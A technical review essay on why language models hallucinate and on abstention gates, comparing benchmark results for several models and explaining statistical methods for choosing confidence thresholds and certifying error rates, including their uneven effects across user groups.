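GPT-5.5 gave about eight times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon, although their shortfall rates were 43% and 41%. The comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-5.5 was tested on an older version of the benchmark. Version 1.1 left out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so GPT-5.5 would probably have got fewer questions right. Comparisons within one version are safer. On version 1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the same shortfall, but GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 49% of questions and Grok 4 to 39%. On version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 got more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon but gave nearly five times as many wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon is probably the better choice if a person can look up whatever the model declines to answer, but Claude Fable 5.1 is better if a missing answer does as much harm as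 a wrong one.

Gemini 4 Carbon must have been fairly good at picking out the questions it couldn't answer, rather than just declining often, because it got 59% of questions right. GPT-5.5 would have got about 7% right if it had withheld answers at random until only 5% of questions received a wrong one. A related model, Gemini 4 Argon, has an even lower hallucination rate of 4%, but its net score is outside the top three, which means it got fewer than half of the questions right.

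A low hallucination rate can also be misleading. Jackson and colleagues class Claude 4.5 Haiku among the more reliable models because its rate was only 26%. But it gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 only because it gave far fewer answers. An answer from Haiku was about as likely to be wrong as one from GPT-5. Haiku's gate was still useful, since the model had much less knowledge than GPT-5 and would have had a higher selective risk if it had answered everything. A model that always abstained would have a hallucination rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models at launch.

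### Why models guess, and what declining can fix

One explanation for these differences is that models mostly have the information they need to avoid their errors, but developers have trained them to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a *Nature* article that develops their 2025 paper. They start with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, and prove that this stage leads to errors even if every statement in the text is true.

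The proof turns the model into a classifier. Suppose someone mixes true statements, drawn from the same source as the training text, with an equal number of random false ones. The classifier accepts a statement as true if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible false statements. If *V* is the number of valid statements, then

rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − *V*/*E* − δ

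The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between how often the model and the source of the text produce statements above the threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the two frequencies differed, scaling the model's probabilities up or down would improve its predictions.

The classifier's two kinds of error explain the factor of two. When the classifier accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with probability above 1/*E*, but the statement makes up only 1/(2*E*) of the mixture. When the classifier rejects a true statement, the model gives that statement too little probability. In a calibrated model, the missing probability has to go to other unlikely statements, nearly all of which are false.

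This matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a birthday does not appear in the training text, the model cannot work it out from other birthdays. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens with a method due to Alan Turing, which uses the share of observations that occurred exactly once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a pretrained model should get roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound is lower because it subtracts (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* for *N* training examples, 2/364 for birthdays, and δ. Ignoring δ, the bound is about 19% for a billion examples and 8% for a million.

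Adding statements of "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem, and the proof covers this case. A calibrated model learns to say "I don't know" about as often as it appears in the text, not whenever it lacks a fact. A model that always says "I don't know" can avoid the bound, but only by having a large δ. Kalai and colleagues accept this and conclude that a finished model *should* be poorly calibrated in this sense. The bound therefore applies to pretrained models and does not limit what a gate can do afterwards, which is why OpenAI says that hallucinations are not inevitable. However, the missing birthdays remain in the shortfall until the model can look them up.

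Later stages of training could teach the model to decline to answer, but most benchmarks discourage this. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty.

They also ran an experiment that fills a gap in OpenAI's earlier comparison of o4-mini with a newer small model, which did not show how many of the declined questions the newer model could have answered. This time they compared o4-mini with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, and asked every question a second time with an instruction to guess if unsure:

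| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When both models guessed, they performed almost equally well, so nearly all of the difference in their usual error rates (21% for GPT-5-mini and 77% for the other model) came from GPT-5-mini declining to answer more often. Declining lowered its share of right answers by about 6 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 56 points.

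Abstention policy had by far the largest effect on the released-error rate, but it was not enough to control selective risk. GPT-5-mini answered 36.8% of the questions, and 57% of those answers were wrong. It could get only about 21.8% of all questions right, so at that coverage at least 41% of its answers would have been wrong even with perfect ordering. An abstention rule that detected every error could have made the answers trustworthy only by cutting coverage much further.

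### Asking twice

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple gate on four leading models from late 2025, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. The gate releases the first answer if they agree and abstains otherwise.

The article reports each model's accuracy and its score when each wrong answer loses one point. Accuracy minus this score is the released-error rate. The table shows the results without and with the gate. The floor is calculated from each model's accuracy when told to guess, which was 71%, 50%, 49% and 46% respectively.

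| Model | Right | Wrong | Coverage with gate | Selective risk | Perfect-ordering floor with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 70% | 28% → 13% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 56% | 47% → 25% | 11% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 51% | 49% → 29% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 54% | 45% → 37% | 15% |

The gate removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for the first three models, but only a third for Claude Opus 4.5, which already declined about a third of the questions without it. For every model, the gate withheld a larger fraction of the wrong answers than of the right ones. For GPT-5, it withheld 68% of the wrong answers and 14% of the right ones. So these models had information about their own errors that they didn't use. But the gate lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who chose between systems on accuracy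 alone would have rejected it.

The floors show whether a better confidence score alone could lower a model's selective risk to a given target. For a selective risk of 5% at the coverage in the table, Gemini 3 Pro would need 67% accuracy and has 71%, so a better score could be enough. Grok 4 has just enough accuracy, but its score would have to be almost perfect. GPT-5 would need 53% accuracy and has 50%, and Claude Opus 4.5 would need 51% and has 46%, so these two would have to answer more questions correctly or attempt fewer.

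Kalai and colleagues then told the models how the test would score their answers, which they call an open rubric. Telling GPT-5 that a wrong answer would lose as many points as a correct answer earned raised its score from 0.05 to 0.18, and adding the gate raised it to 0.30. The corresponding scores were 0.43, 0.46 and 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.02, 0.22 and 0.26 for Grok 4, and 0.07, 0.14 and 0.17 for Claude Opus 4.5. With the open rubric, the gate improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero, where the second step picked the better of the two responses and didn't abstain.

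Without the gate, all four models had negative scores when the penalty for an error was three or nine points, so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of three means that more than a quarter of the released answers were wrong, although the instructions implied that the model should answer only if it was more than 75% sure. At a penalty of nine, more than a tenth were wrong, although the implied threshold was 90%. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough to bring their scores up to zero.

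For errors that models can recognise, the results support the claim about incentives. They don't show that better incentives would remove the rest. On between 9% and 20% of questions, models still gave a wrong answer confidently and endorsed it on a second look.

### Errors that pass a high threshold

If a model is most confident about some of its errors, raising the confidence threshold for answering removes correct answers but leaves those errors. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that post-training makes such confident errors much more common. Post-training is the stage after pretraining that turns a text predictor into an assistant, usually by training it to imitate good replies and then to favour the replies people prefer.

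They compared five open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters before and after post-training, on 22,267 factual questions. The confidence score was the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the words of its answer, and the threshold was 0.95. The number of wrong answers above the threshold rose between 10 and 35 times. From the published counts one can work out the coverage and selective risk of a gate at that threshold:

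| Model | Wrong answers released | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 11% → 25% | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 9% → 31% | 3% → 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 6% → 25% | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 8% → 24% | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 13% → 39% | 4% → 23% |

The increases in released errors partly reflect higher coverage. For Qwen3-8B, the 35-fold increase is the product of a 3.6-fold rise in the number of answers released and a 9.9-fold rise in the share of them that were wrong. This is still a severe failure for anyone who sets a threshold of 0.95 and expects about 5% of the answers to be wrong. Every coverage in the table is below the model's accuracy, so a perfect ordering of the answers would have released no errors at the same coverage.

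It is less clear how much worse the ranking became. If post-training had raised all the confidence scores without changing their order, more errors would have passed 0.95, and a higher threshold would have restored the old results. Testing this requires comparing the models at the same coverage, which the counts at a single threshold don't allow. Measured accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 percentage points in all five models, which would raise selective risk even if the scores ranked answers as well as before.

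Huang and colleagues took questions that a post-trained model had got confidently wrong and sampled ten new answers to each. In 68% of cases the model kept giving the same false answer, so asking again does little to reveal such errors. The AUROC of semantic entropy, a score based on how much the meaning of a model's answers varies between samples, also fell from 0.78 to 0.51. AUROC is the probability that a random right answer gets a better score than a random wrong one, so 0.51 is barely better than chance, which is 0.5.

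Huang and colleagues also tested five remedies that leave the model unchanged, on a LLaMA model that made 324 confident errors on 4,422 questions. They required a remedy to keep at least 97% of the right answers, and the best one that did so removed only 8.3% of the confident errors. Most of the gates discussed so far give up far more than 3% of right answers. The gate that asks twice, for example, withheld 14% of GPT-5's. The result shows that these remedies are weak when they must keep nearly all the right answers, but it doesn't show that a gate allowed to withhold more of them would fail.

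Huang and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to direct preference optimization, a common method that trains a model to make a preferred reply more probable relative to a rejected one. The pressure to widen the gap weakens as the gap grows but never stops, so with enough training the model can become very sure of a claim it has no knowledge about. They proposed a limit on the gap, which is stricter where the original model was uncertain. After eight passes through the training data, Mistral-7B made 1,559 confident errors with this limit and 2,409 without it. After a single pass, it made 1,591 with the limit and 1,630 without it. The limit mostly prevents the damage from excessive training and leaves most of the confident errors in place.

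Another experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that changes to the model are only part of the cause of the increase in confident errors. They ran the post-trained models both with the usual chat format and with the plain prompts used for the original models. The original Qwen3-8B made 92 confident errors, while the post-trained model made 924 in the chat format and 378 with plain prompts. (These counts differ from those in the table, where the same pair made 50 and 1,768.) With plain prompts, 34% of the increase remained for Qwen3-8B, 15% for LLaMA-3-8B and 51% for Mistral-7B. Most of the increase therefore disappeared for two of the three models when they were given plain prompts, so the counts do not support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the changed model accounts for most of it.

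None of these percentages can be applied to leading models, which are much larger, were trained differently, and usually reason at length before they answer. Small models also lack many of the obscure facts needed to answer these questions. The negative scores that Kalai and colleagues found show that overconfidence also affected the best models of late 2025, and Gemini 4 Carbon's 7% shows that overconfidence varies a great deal. Developers therefore have to measure it for each model and score.

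### Better scores and better answers

When a new method lowers selective risk, it may have improved the confidence score, the answers, or both. One way to isolate the score's effect is to keep the answers fixed. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) did this with multiple-choice questions. After a model picked an answer, Phalod asked the same model whether that answer was correct and used the probability of "True" as the new score. The old score was the length-adjusted probability of the chosen option.

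With Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the new score raised coverage at a selective risk of 10% from 0.9% to 46.3% without changing any answers. At 80% coverage, it cut selective risk from 36.9% to 27.1%. Qwen-7B got 60.2% of the questions right, so even a perfect ranking would leave a risk of 24.8% at that coverage. The new score had therefore removed about four fifths of the ranking error there, and further progress would have to come mostly from better answers. Better ranking could still help more at 50% coverage, where the risk was 12.1% and a perfect ranking would reduce it to zero.

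The same method helped Qwen-7B much less on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions. At 80% coverage, selective risk fell from 44.4% to 39.5%, but holding risk to 10% left coverage below 1%. Phalod suggests that a model may detect reasoning errors more easily than misconceptions, but adds that the two tests differ in too many ways to settle this. A misconception that leads a model to a wrong answer may well also lead it to accept that answer when it checks.

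Phalod also tested a third score, the probability of the chosen option without adjusting for length. This sometimes did better than self-checking and needed no second question. On ARC-Challenge, for example, its selective risk at 80% coverage was 23.5%, which is below the 24.8% floor for the original answers, so better ranking alone cannot explain it. Removing the length adjustment also changed which options the model picked, and some of the improvement came from getting more questions right.

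Abstention training raises the same problem on a larger scale. Here the gate is inside the model, which learns during training both how to answer and when to decline. One such method, TruthRL, gives the model +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared it with an ordinary threshold on the original model. They set the threshold so that both systems answered the same number of questions, which they call matched coverage, and split selective risk as follows:

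selective risk = *r*₀/*c* − *G*ans − (1 − *c*)/*c* × *G*dis

In this formula *r*₀ is the original model's error rate without a gate. *G*ans is the net number of wrong answers that training turned into right ones, divided by the number of questions answered. *G*dis is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

Suppose the original model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. After abstention training, it answers 700 questions and declines 300, including 250 that the original model got wrong. Training also corrects a net 35 of the remaining answers. That leaves 400 − 250 − 35 = 115 wrong answers out of 700, a selective risk of 16.4%. If the original model had used a threshold to decline the same 300 questions, 150 of its 700 answers would have been wrong, or 21.4%. The difference of five percentage points is entirely due to better answers.

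The actual results, for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions, look much like this. On average, the original model would have got 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined wrong. A threshold on semantic entropy did just as well, at 84.6%, while a threshold on the average word probability reached only 59.5%. TruthRL's answers improved in all nine combinations, by 5.1 points on average. Its advantage over a good threshold therefore came from answering better and not from knowing better when to decline. (The split counts a question as rightly declined if the *original* model got it wrong, even if the trained model could have answered it.)

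Semantic entropy worked well for Zhang and colleagues but hardly at all for Huang and colleagues, although both groups used Qwen3-8B and LLaMA-3.1-8B and overlapping sets of questions. With LLaMA-3.1-8B on the trivia questions, Zhang and colleagues cut selective risk from 14.6% to 7.1% by lowering coverage from 92% to 74%. One possible reason for the difference is that they had the models reason step by step before answering. Whatever the reason, a high signal floor with one score and one way of asking doesn't mean that the model has no useful information about its errors.

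Zhang and colleagues then tried training a model only for accuracy and adding the gate afterwards. The training reward was +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including abstaining. The gate was a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether the answer is right. At TruthRL's coverage, average selective risk was 26.0%, compared with 26.9% for TruthRL and 31.5% for the same kind of gate on the original model. The new system had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons with three versions of TruthRL, which differed in their reward for abstaining. Its advantage came from Qwen3-8B, the only one of the three models tested that was built for reasoning. TruthRL was slightly better on average on the other two.

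The training reward encourages guessing in the way Kalai and colleagues criticise, but here a separate gate checks the guesses before they reach the user. Rewarding accuracy may be the better choice with such a gate, though it is harmful when the model itself must decide which answers to withhold. The gate does need refitting after training. Accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, especially in LLaMA-3.1-8B, and the probe kept working because Zhang and colleagues refitted it.

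A separate gate also lets the developer choose the coverage. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.5 moved its coverage by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations, and not always in the expected direction. A developer who needed a lower selective risk could not have got it by changing that reward, but could have raised the threshold on a separate gate.

### Larger models and reasoning training

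Larger models know more, which lowers the perfect-ordering floor, but the evidence that they are better at recognising their errors is mixed. The two sizes of Gemma 3 discussed earlier ranked their answers about equally well. In Phalod's tests on ARC-Challenge, Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters had the same AUROC, about 0.56, when option probabilities were used as the measure of confidence. With self-checking, the larger model reached 0.89 and the smaller one 0.77. Greater size seems to have made the model better at checking an answer without making its option probabilities more informative.

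Jackson and colleagues found that general ability did not reliably predict low hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that most benchmarks placed below the leading ones, had a better net score than newer and generally more capable models such as Kimi K2 Thinking. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a wider spread among 57 models, which were asked about 200 invented species of microbe and allowed to answer "NA". The models described between 0.5% and 92% of these species as if they existed. The best result came from gpt-5-nano, though it beat the much larger gpt-5, at 2.5%, by only four species. A model that always answered "NA" would have scored perfectly on this part of the test, so the result measures willingness to decline rather than the ability to tell real species from invented ones.

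A better test mixes questions that have an answer with questions that don't. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, used 744 such questions, some of them from AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark for abstention. They tested three sizes of Qwen3, a family of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering:

| Model | Answerable questions solved | Unanswerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions declined after brief training |
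|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85% | 54% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B | 91% | 47% | 86% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92% | 48% | 86% |

The larger models solved more of the answerable questions but declined slightly fewer of the unanswerable ones. They often answered even after noting that information was missing. For example, one question asks for the price of a 36-minute payphone call but gives the rate only for the minutes after the sixteenth. The models typically stated in their reasoning that the initial rate was missing, then assumed one and gave an exact price. When its reasoning explicitly identified missing information, Qwen3-4B still made up an answer more than 40% of the time.

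Li and Gu blame training that rewards a model for reaching a final answer. That fits what Kalai and colleagues say about benchmarks, but all three models are reasoning models, so the results can't show how they would have behaved without such training. Phalod's results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, which learned from the outputs of a larger reasoning model, don't settle the question either. Self-checking made the model's ranking worse, but the model got only 28% of the ARC-Challenge questions right, close to what guessing among four options would give. It had to choose an answer without reasoning first, which may not have suited it.

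Whatever the cause, the problem was easy to reduce. The brief training in the last column consisted of ten small updates on the payphone question alone, which taught the model to respond as if its instructions had told it to abstain from unanswerable questions. After this training, Qwen3-4B declined more of the unanswerable questions than the 75% it declined with the instruction in its prompt. Training on the same question with the missing rate restored had no such effect. The abstention training had small side effects. Qwen3-4B solved 87% of the answerable questions instead of 91%, and wrongly declined 3%.

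Such a large change from so little training suggests that the models already had the information and that only their policy needed to change. But a missing price can be detected from the question itself. When a model has learned a fact wrongly, the question contains no sign of the error, and there is no reason to expect ten updates to reveal it.

The leading models have become better at answering questions correctly and at declining when they don't know the answer. When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, the model with the best net score got 36% of the questions right and 31% wrong. Within a year, Gemini 4 Carbon got 59% right and 5% wrong on a harder set. Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy on that set, still gave a wrong answer instead of declining on about two thirds of the questions it didn't get right.

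## Choosing a threshold and proving the error rate from test data

The error rates in the last section were measured on particular sets of test questions, and a model's true rate may be higher. If a developer also picks the threshold that did best on those questions, the measured rate is probably too low, because that threshold did best partly by luck.

The simplest way to set a threshold is to take the lowest one at which the observed error rate meets the target. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, using an 8-billion-parameter model, biomedical questions and entropy-based confidence scores, including semantic entropy. At strict targets, the error rate on new questions stayed well above the target. Much of the problem was a high signal floor, and adding a probe trained to predict correctness brought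 the results closer to the target. Even with a good score, though, a threshold chosen this way leaves no margin for sampling error.

A procedure that does leave a margin has five steps:

1. Fix the highest acceptable selective risk, *r*, and the acceptable probability, δ, of certifying a threshold that exceeds it.
2. Set aside labelled cases that played no part in building the model or the score.
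3. List the thresholds to try.
4. For each threshold, count the errors among the released answers and calculate an upper bound on the true error rate.
5. Make the bounds stricter to allow for having tried several thresholds, and choose the one with the highest coverage among those that pass.

With δ at 5%, the developer can claim 95% confidence. If many developers followed the procedure, each with a fresh random sample of cases, at most 5% would certify a threshold whose true risk was above the limit.

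### Bounding the error rate at one threshold

Suppose the developer fixes a single threshold in advance and the gate releases *n* test answers, of which *k* are wrong. The upper bound is the error rate *b* at which *k* or fewer errors would have a probability of only δ:

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over *j* = 0, 1, …, *k*

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* answers are wrong. If there are no errors, the equation becomes (1 − *b*)ⁿ = δ, so *b* is about ln(1/δ)/*n*. At 95% confidence, ln 20 is almost exactly 3, and the bound is 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table shows how many released answers a developer needs at 95% confidence:

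| Limit on selective risk | No errors | One error | Two errors | Cases at 5% coverage, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 | 6,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 | 60,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million | 60 million |

Only released answers count towards *n*, so lower coverage means more test data is needed. A developer who labels the data before choosing a threshold needs all 60,000 labels to prove a risk of 0.1%. A developer who fixes the threshold first can run the gate and label only the 3,000 answers it releases.

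These are minimum numbers, and a system that meets the limit can easily fail the test. If its true risk is 0.05%, half the limit, 3,000 released answers will contain at least one error 78% of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026), a report on testing AI for trains, gives a standard formula for the sample size needed to make passing likely. For a 95% chance, this system would need about 31,500 released answers, or 630,000 cases at 5% coverage. A system with a true risk of 0.001% would pass the 3,000-answer test 97% of the time, so greater accuracy or a better confidence score also reduces the testing needed for certification.

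### Accounting for the search

Each extra threshold the developer tries is another chance to pass by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 100 thresholds, each has to pass at a δ of 0.05% instead of 5%. The number of error-free answers needed to prove that the risk is at most 0.1% then rises from about 3,000 to about 7,600, because ln(1/δ) rises from about 3 to about 7.6.

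Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the number of tests with a binary search. Their algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, works as follows:

1. Sort the *m* labelled cases by confidence score.
2. Set the threshold at the score of the middle case and count the errors among the answers that score at least as high.
3. Calculate the exact binomial bound, with δ divided by the total number of steps.
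4. If the bound is below the limit, move to a lower threshold, halfway through the cases that remain on that side. Otherwise, move to a higher one in the same way.
5. After log₂ *m* steps, rounded up, return the last threshold and its bound.

With 5,000 cases, the search takes 13 steps, so the correction divides δ by 13 instead of 5,000. The last threshold may have failed, so the developer has to check that its bound is below the limit.

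The proof treats the thresholds as fixed in advance, but each one after the first depends on earlier results. Dividing by the number of steps is still enough if a stricter threshold never raises the true selective risk, because the search can then certify an unsafe threshold only by making a mistake somewhere along a single path. If the risk goes up and down as the threshold rises, which can happen with a poor score, the correction may be too small.

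Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on an image classifier with 93.5% accuracy, aiming to keep the error rate among released answers below 1% with 99.9% confidence. On the 5,000 images used for the search, the chosen threshold released 78% of the answers, and 0.79% of those were wrong. On another 5,000 images, 0.92% of the released answers were wrong. The paper reports a bound of 0.99%, but the search results, 31 errors in 3,911 answers, give an exact 99.9% bound of about 1.3%, or 1.5% after dividing δ by 13 to correct for the search. The threshold may well meet the 1% limit, but the data support that with only about 89% confidence, before correcting for the search. The paper's best-known result, a guaranteed 2% error rate at almost 60% coverage on ImageNet, needs the same check.

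In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) treat each threshold as a hypothesis to test. The developer lists the thresholds before looking at the labelled data and assumes that each has a selective risk above *r*. The p-value is the probability of getting *k* or fewer errors among the released answers if the true risk were exactly *r*. With two errors in 1,000 answers and a limit of 1%, the p-value is 0.27%. That is low enough to certify the threshold at 95% confidence if it is the only one tested, but too high if 100 are tested, because a Bonferroni correction then requires 0.05%.

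Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a less conservative correction called fixed-sequence testing. The developer puts the thresholds in order, usually from strictest to most lenient, tests each one at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. All the thresholds before that are certified, and the developer can use whichever has the highest coverage. To certify an unsafe threshold, the procedure would have to pass the first unsafe one in the sequence, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. It therefore needs no further correction, even if the risk goes up and down along the sequence. However, the strictest threshold releases the fewest answers, so it may fail for lack of data and end the search immediately. A developer who needs 3,000 released answers should start at a threshold likely to release at least that many.

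For a 0.1% limit at 95% confidence, with no errors and 5% coverage, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | δ for each test | Released answers | Labelled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, fixed in advance | 5% | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| Fixed sequence | 5% | 3,000 at the first threshold | 60,000 |
| Binary search, 17 steps | 0.29% | 5,800 | 117,000 |
| 100 thresholds, Bonferroni | 0.05% | 7,600 | 152,000 |

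Without the correction, the error rate can exceed the limit more often than the confidence level allows. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) chose the most lenient of 100 thresholds whose 95% upper bound on the error rate was at most 10%, without correcting for the search. They expected the error rate on the test half of the data to exceed 10% in at most 5% of trials, but it did so in 9% to 11%, depending on the model. The uncorrected search is a more likely cause than the one they give, a loose bound from having few calibration cases, because a loose bound would make violations rarer. The small test halves probably contributed too, since the observed error rate in a small sample can exceed 10% by chance even if the true rate does not.

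### Certifying coverage as well

Whoever handles the declined cases needs to know how often the system will answer, which a certificate for selective risk does not show. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, certify selective risk, coverage and usefulness together. In their method, the developer trains the model and score on one part of the data, chooses the candidate thresholds and the targets on a second, and uses a third only once, for certification.

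For each candidate, the method scores a declined case as zero and a released answer as its loss minus the limit *r*. With right-or-wrong grading, the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. If the true average score is below zero, the selective risk is below *r*. The method calculates an upper bound on this average and lower bounds on coverage and usefulness (the value of the released answers minus the penalty for abstaining). It then chooses the most useful candidate that meets both the risk limit and the coverage minimum. If none does, it returns "infeasible".

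This method also works for graded losses, such as the share of pixels a system labels wrongly, but it can require more labelled cases than the Bonferroni method. By its formula, proving that the risk is at most 0.1% with 100 candidate thresholds, no errors and 5% coverage takes about 565,000 labelled cases, nearly four times as many. For right-or-wrong grading, a developer can reduce this number by combining the exact binomial bound on risk with a separate one on coverage. Measuring coverage requires no labels, and 152,000 cases are enough to measure it to within about 0.1 percentage points.

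### Failures too rare to observe

If a developer tests 10,000 released answers and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be 0.03%, which is 300 times a limit of one in a million.

Raising the threshold may lower the true selective risk, but it also releases fewer answers from the same test set, which loosens the bound the developer can prove. With 10,000 test cases and no errors among the released answers, the bound is 0.06% at 50% coverage and 0.6% at 5% coverage. Once the gate has removed every observed error, further abstention raises the bound. To prove a lower failure rate, the developer needs many more test cases or another kind of evidence, such as a safety case that explains why the failure cannot occur.

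The released-error rate behaves differently because its denominator includes declined cases. If a test of 10,000 cases produces no released errors, the bound is 0.03% at any coverage. A developer can also bound this rate without labels. If the gate releases at most one case in a million, the released-error rate cannot exceed one in a million, even if every released answer is wrong.

### What conformal abstention guarantees

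The best-known statistical guarantee for abstaining language models is a bound on the released-error rate. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, have a model answer each question several times and use the agreement between its answers as the confidence score. The loss is 1 if the model releases a wrong answer and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. Given *n* labelled cases and a limit α, the method chooses the lowest threshold at which

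(released errors + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 allows for the next case being an error. The method relies on the fact that withholding more answers never raises the released-error rate. For a limit of 0.1%, the method needs only 999 labelled cases, whereas proving a selective risk of 0.1% at 5% coverage needs 60,000.

Two differences explain this gap. First, the guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. For any particular set, the simplest argument gives 95% confidence only that the rate is below 20 times the limit. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also offer a version that reduces this factor to about 2.7 by splitting the data into three parts and using the strictest of the three resulting thresholds. Proving the limit itself with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 cases with no released errors. Second, the guarantee divides errors by all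 cases instead of by released answers, which accounts for the rest of the gap, from 3,000 to 60,000 cases.

A limit on selective risk is stronger than the same limit on the released-error rate. The released-error rate is selective risk times coverage, so limiting selective risk limits it too, but a low released-error rate can hide a high selective risk when coverage is low. At 5% coverage, for example, a released-error rate of 0.1% means a selective risk of 2%. With at least 999 cases, conformal abstention can always meet its 0.1% limit on the released-error rate, however poor the model, because a high enough threshold withholds every answer. A procedure for certifying selective risk may find no acceptable threshold, in which case the developer needs more data, a better score or better answers.

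Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that users care more about selective risk, since they can see whether the model has answered. They propose a lower bound on the share of released answers that are right: the model's accuracy times the share of right answers the gate keeps, divided by coverage. But the proof treats accuracy on the calibration questions as the true accuracy. If a model gets 70 of 100 calibration questions right, its true accuracy could plausibly be 62%, and the bound doesn't account for that uncertainty.

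### Groups with higher error rates than the average

A valid bound on selective risk limits only the average error rate across everyone who receives an answer. If a group receives a share *g* of the released answers, its selective risk can be as high as *r*/*g* without breaking an overall limit of *r*. With a limit of 1%, a group that receives 2% of the released answers could get wrong answers half the time. Wiesbrock gives the example of a train that may miss a person on the track in at most one case in 100 million. It could meet this limit on average while missing people with dark skin twice as often as allowed.

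Abstention can widen such differences. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested gates on five image and text datasets in which models tend to rely on misleading cues. Average accuracy among released answers rose on all five as the gate withheld more. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, however, accuracy fell for the worst-off group, because the model was more confident about its wrong answers for that group than its right ones. On a language task, withholding half of all answers raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-off group and from 77% to 95% for the next one, so the ratio between their error rates rose from 1.5 to 5.

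A separate threshold for each group is not always possible. In one of the image sets, the task is to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Many patients with fluid already have a drainage tube, so a model may learn to rely on the tube. It then misses patients with fluid but no tube, who are the ones most likely to be undiagnosed and untreated. The gate cannot apply a separate threshold to these patients, because identifying them would require already knowing who has fluid. Jones and colleagues got better results by training models to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention. Abstaining then improved accuracy for all groups, although this training required group labels.

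Language can divide users in the same way. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, November 2026) tested seven open-weight models on multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. On average, a model could answer 7.6% of the questions in an African language without exceeding its own error rate in English. This coverage would have been 50.8% if the confidence scores had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, because the models were about half as accurate in the African languages as in English. Better confidence scores could therefore raise coverage to about half, but only better answers could raise it further. Recalibration left coverage unchanged because it kept the answers in the same order.

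Grimbly chose each threshold on the same questions used to score it, so these figures describe what was possible in hindsight and don't guarantee an error rate on new questions. Each language had 500 questions, so 7.6% coverage is about 38 answers. Even if all 38 were right, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 8%.

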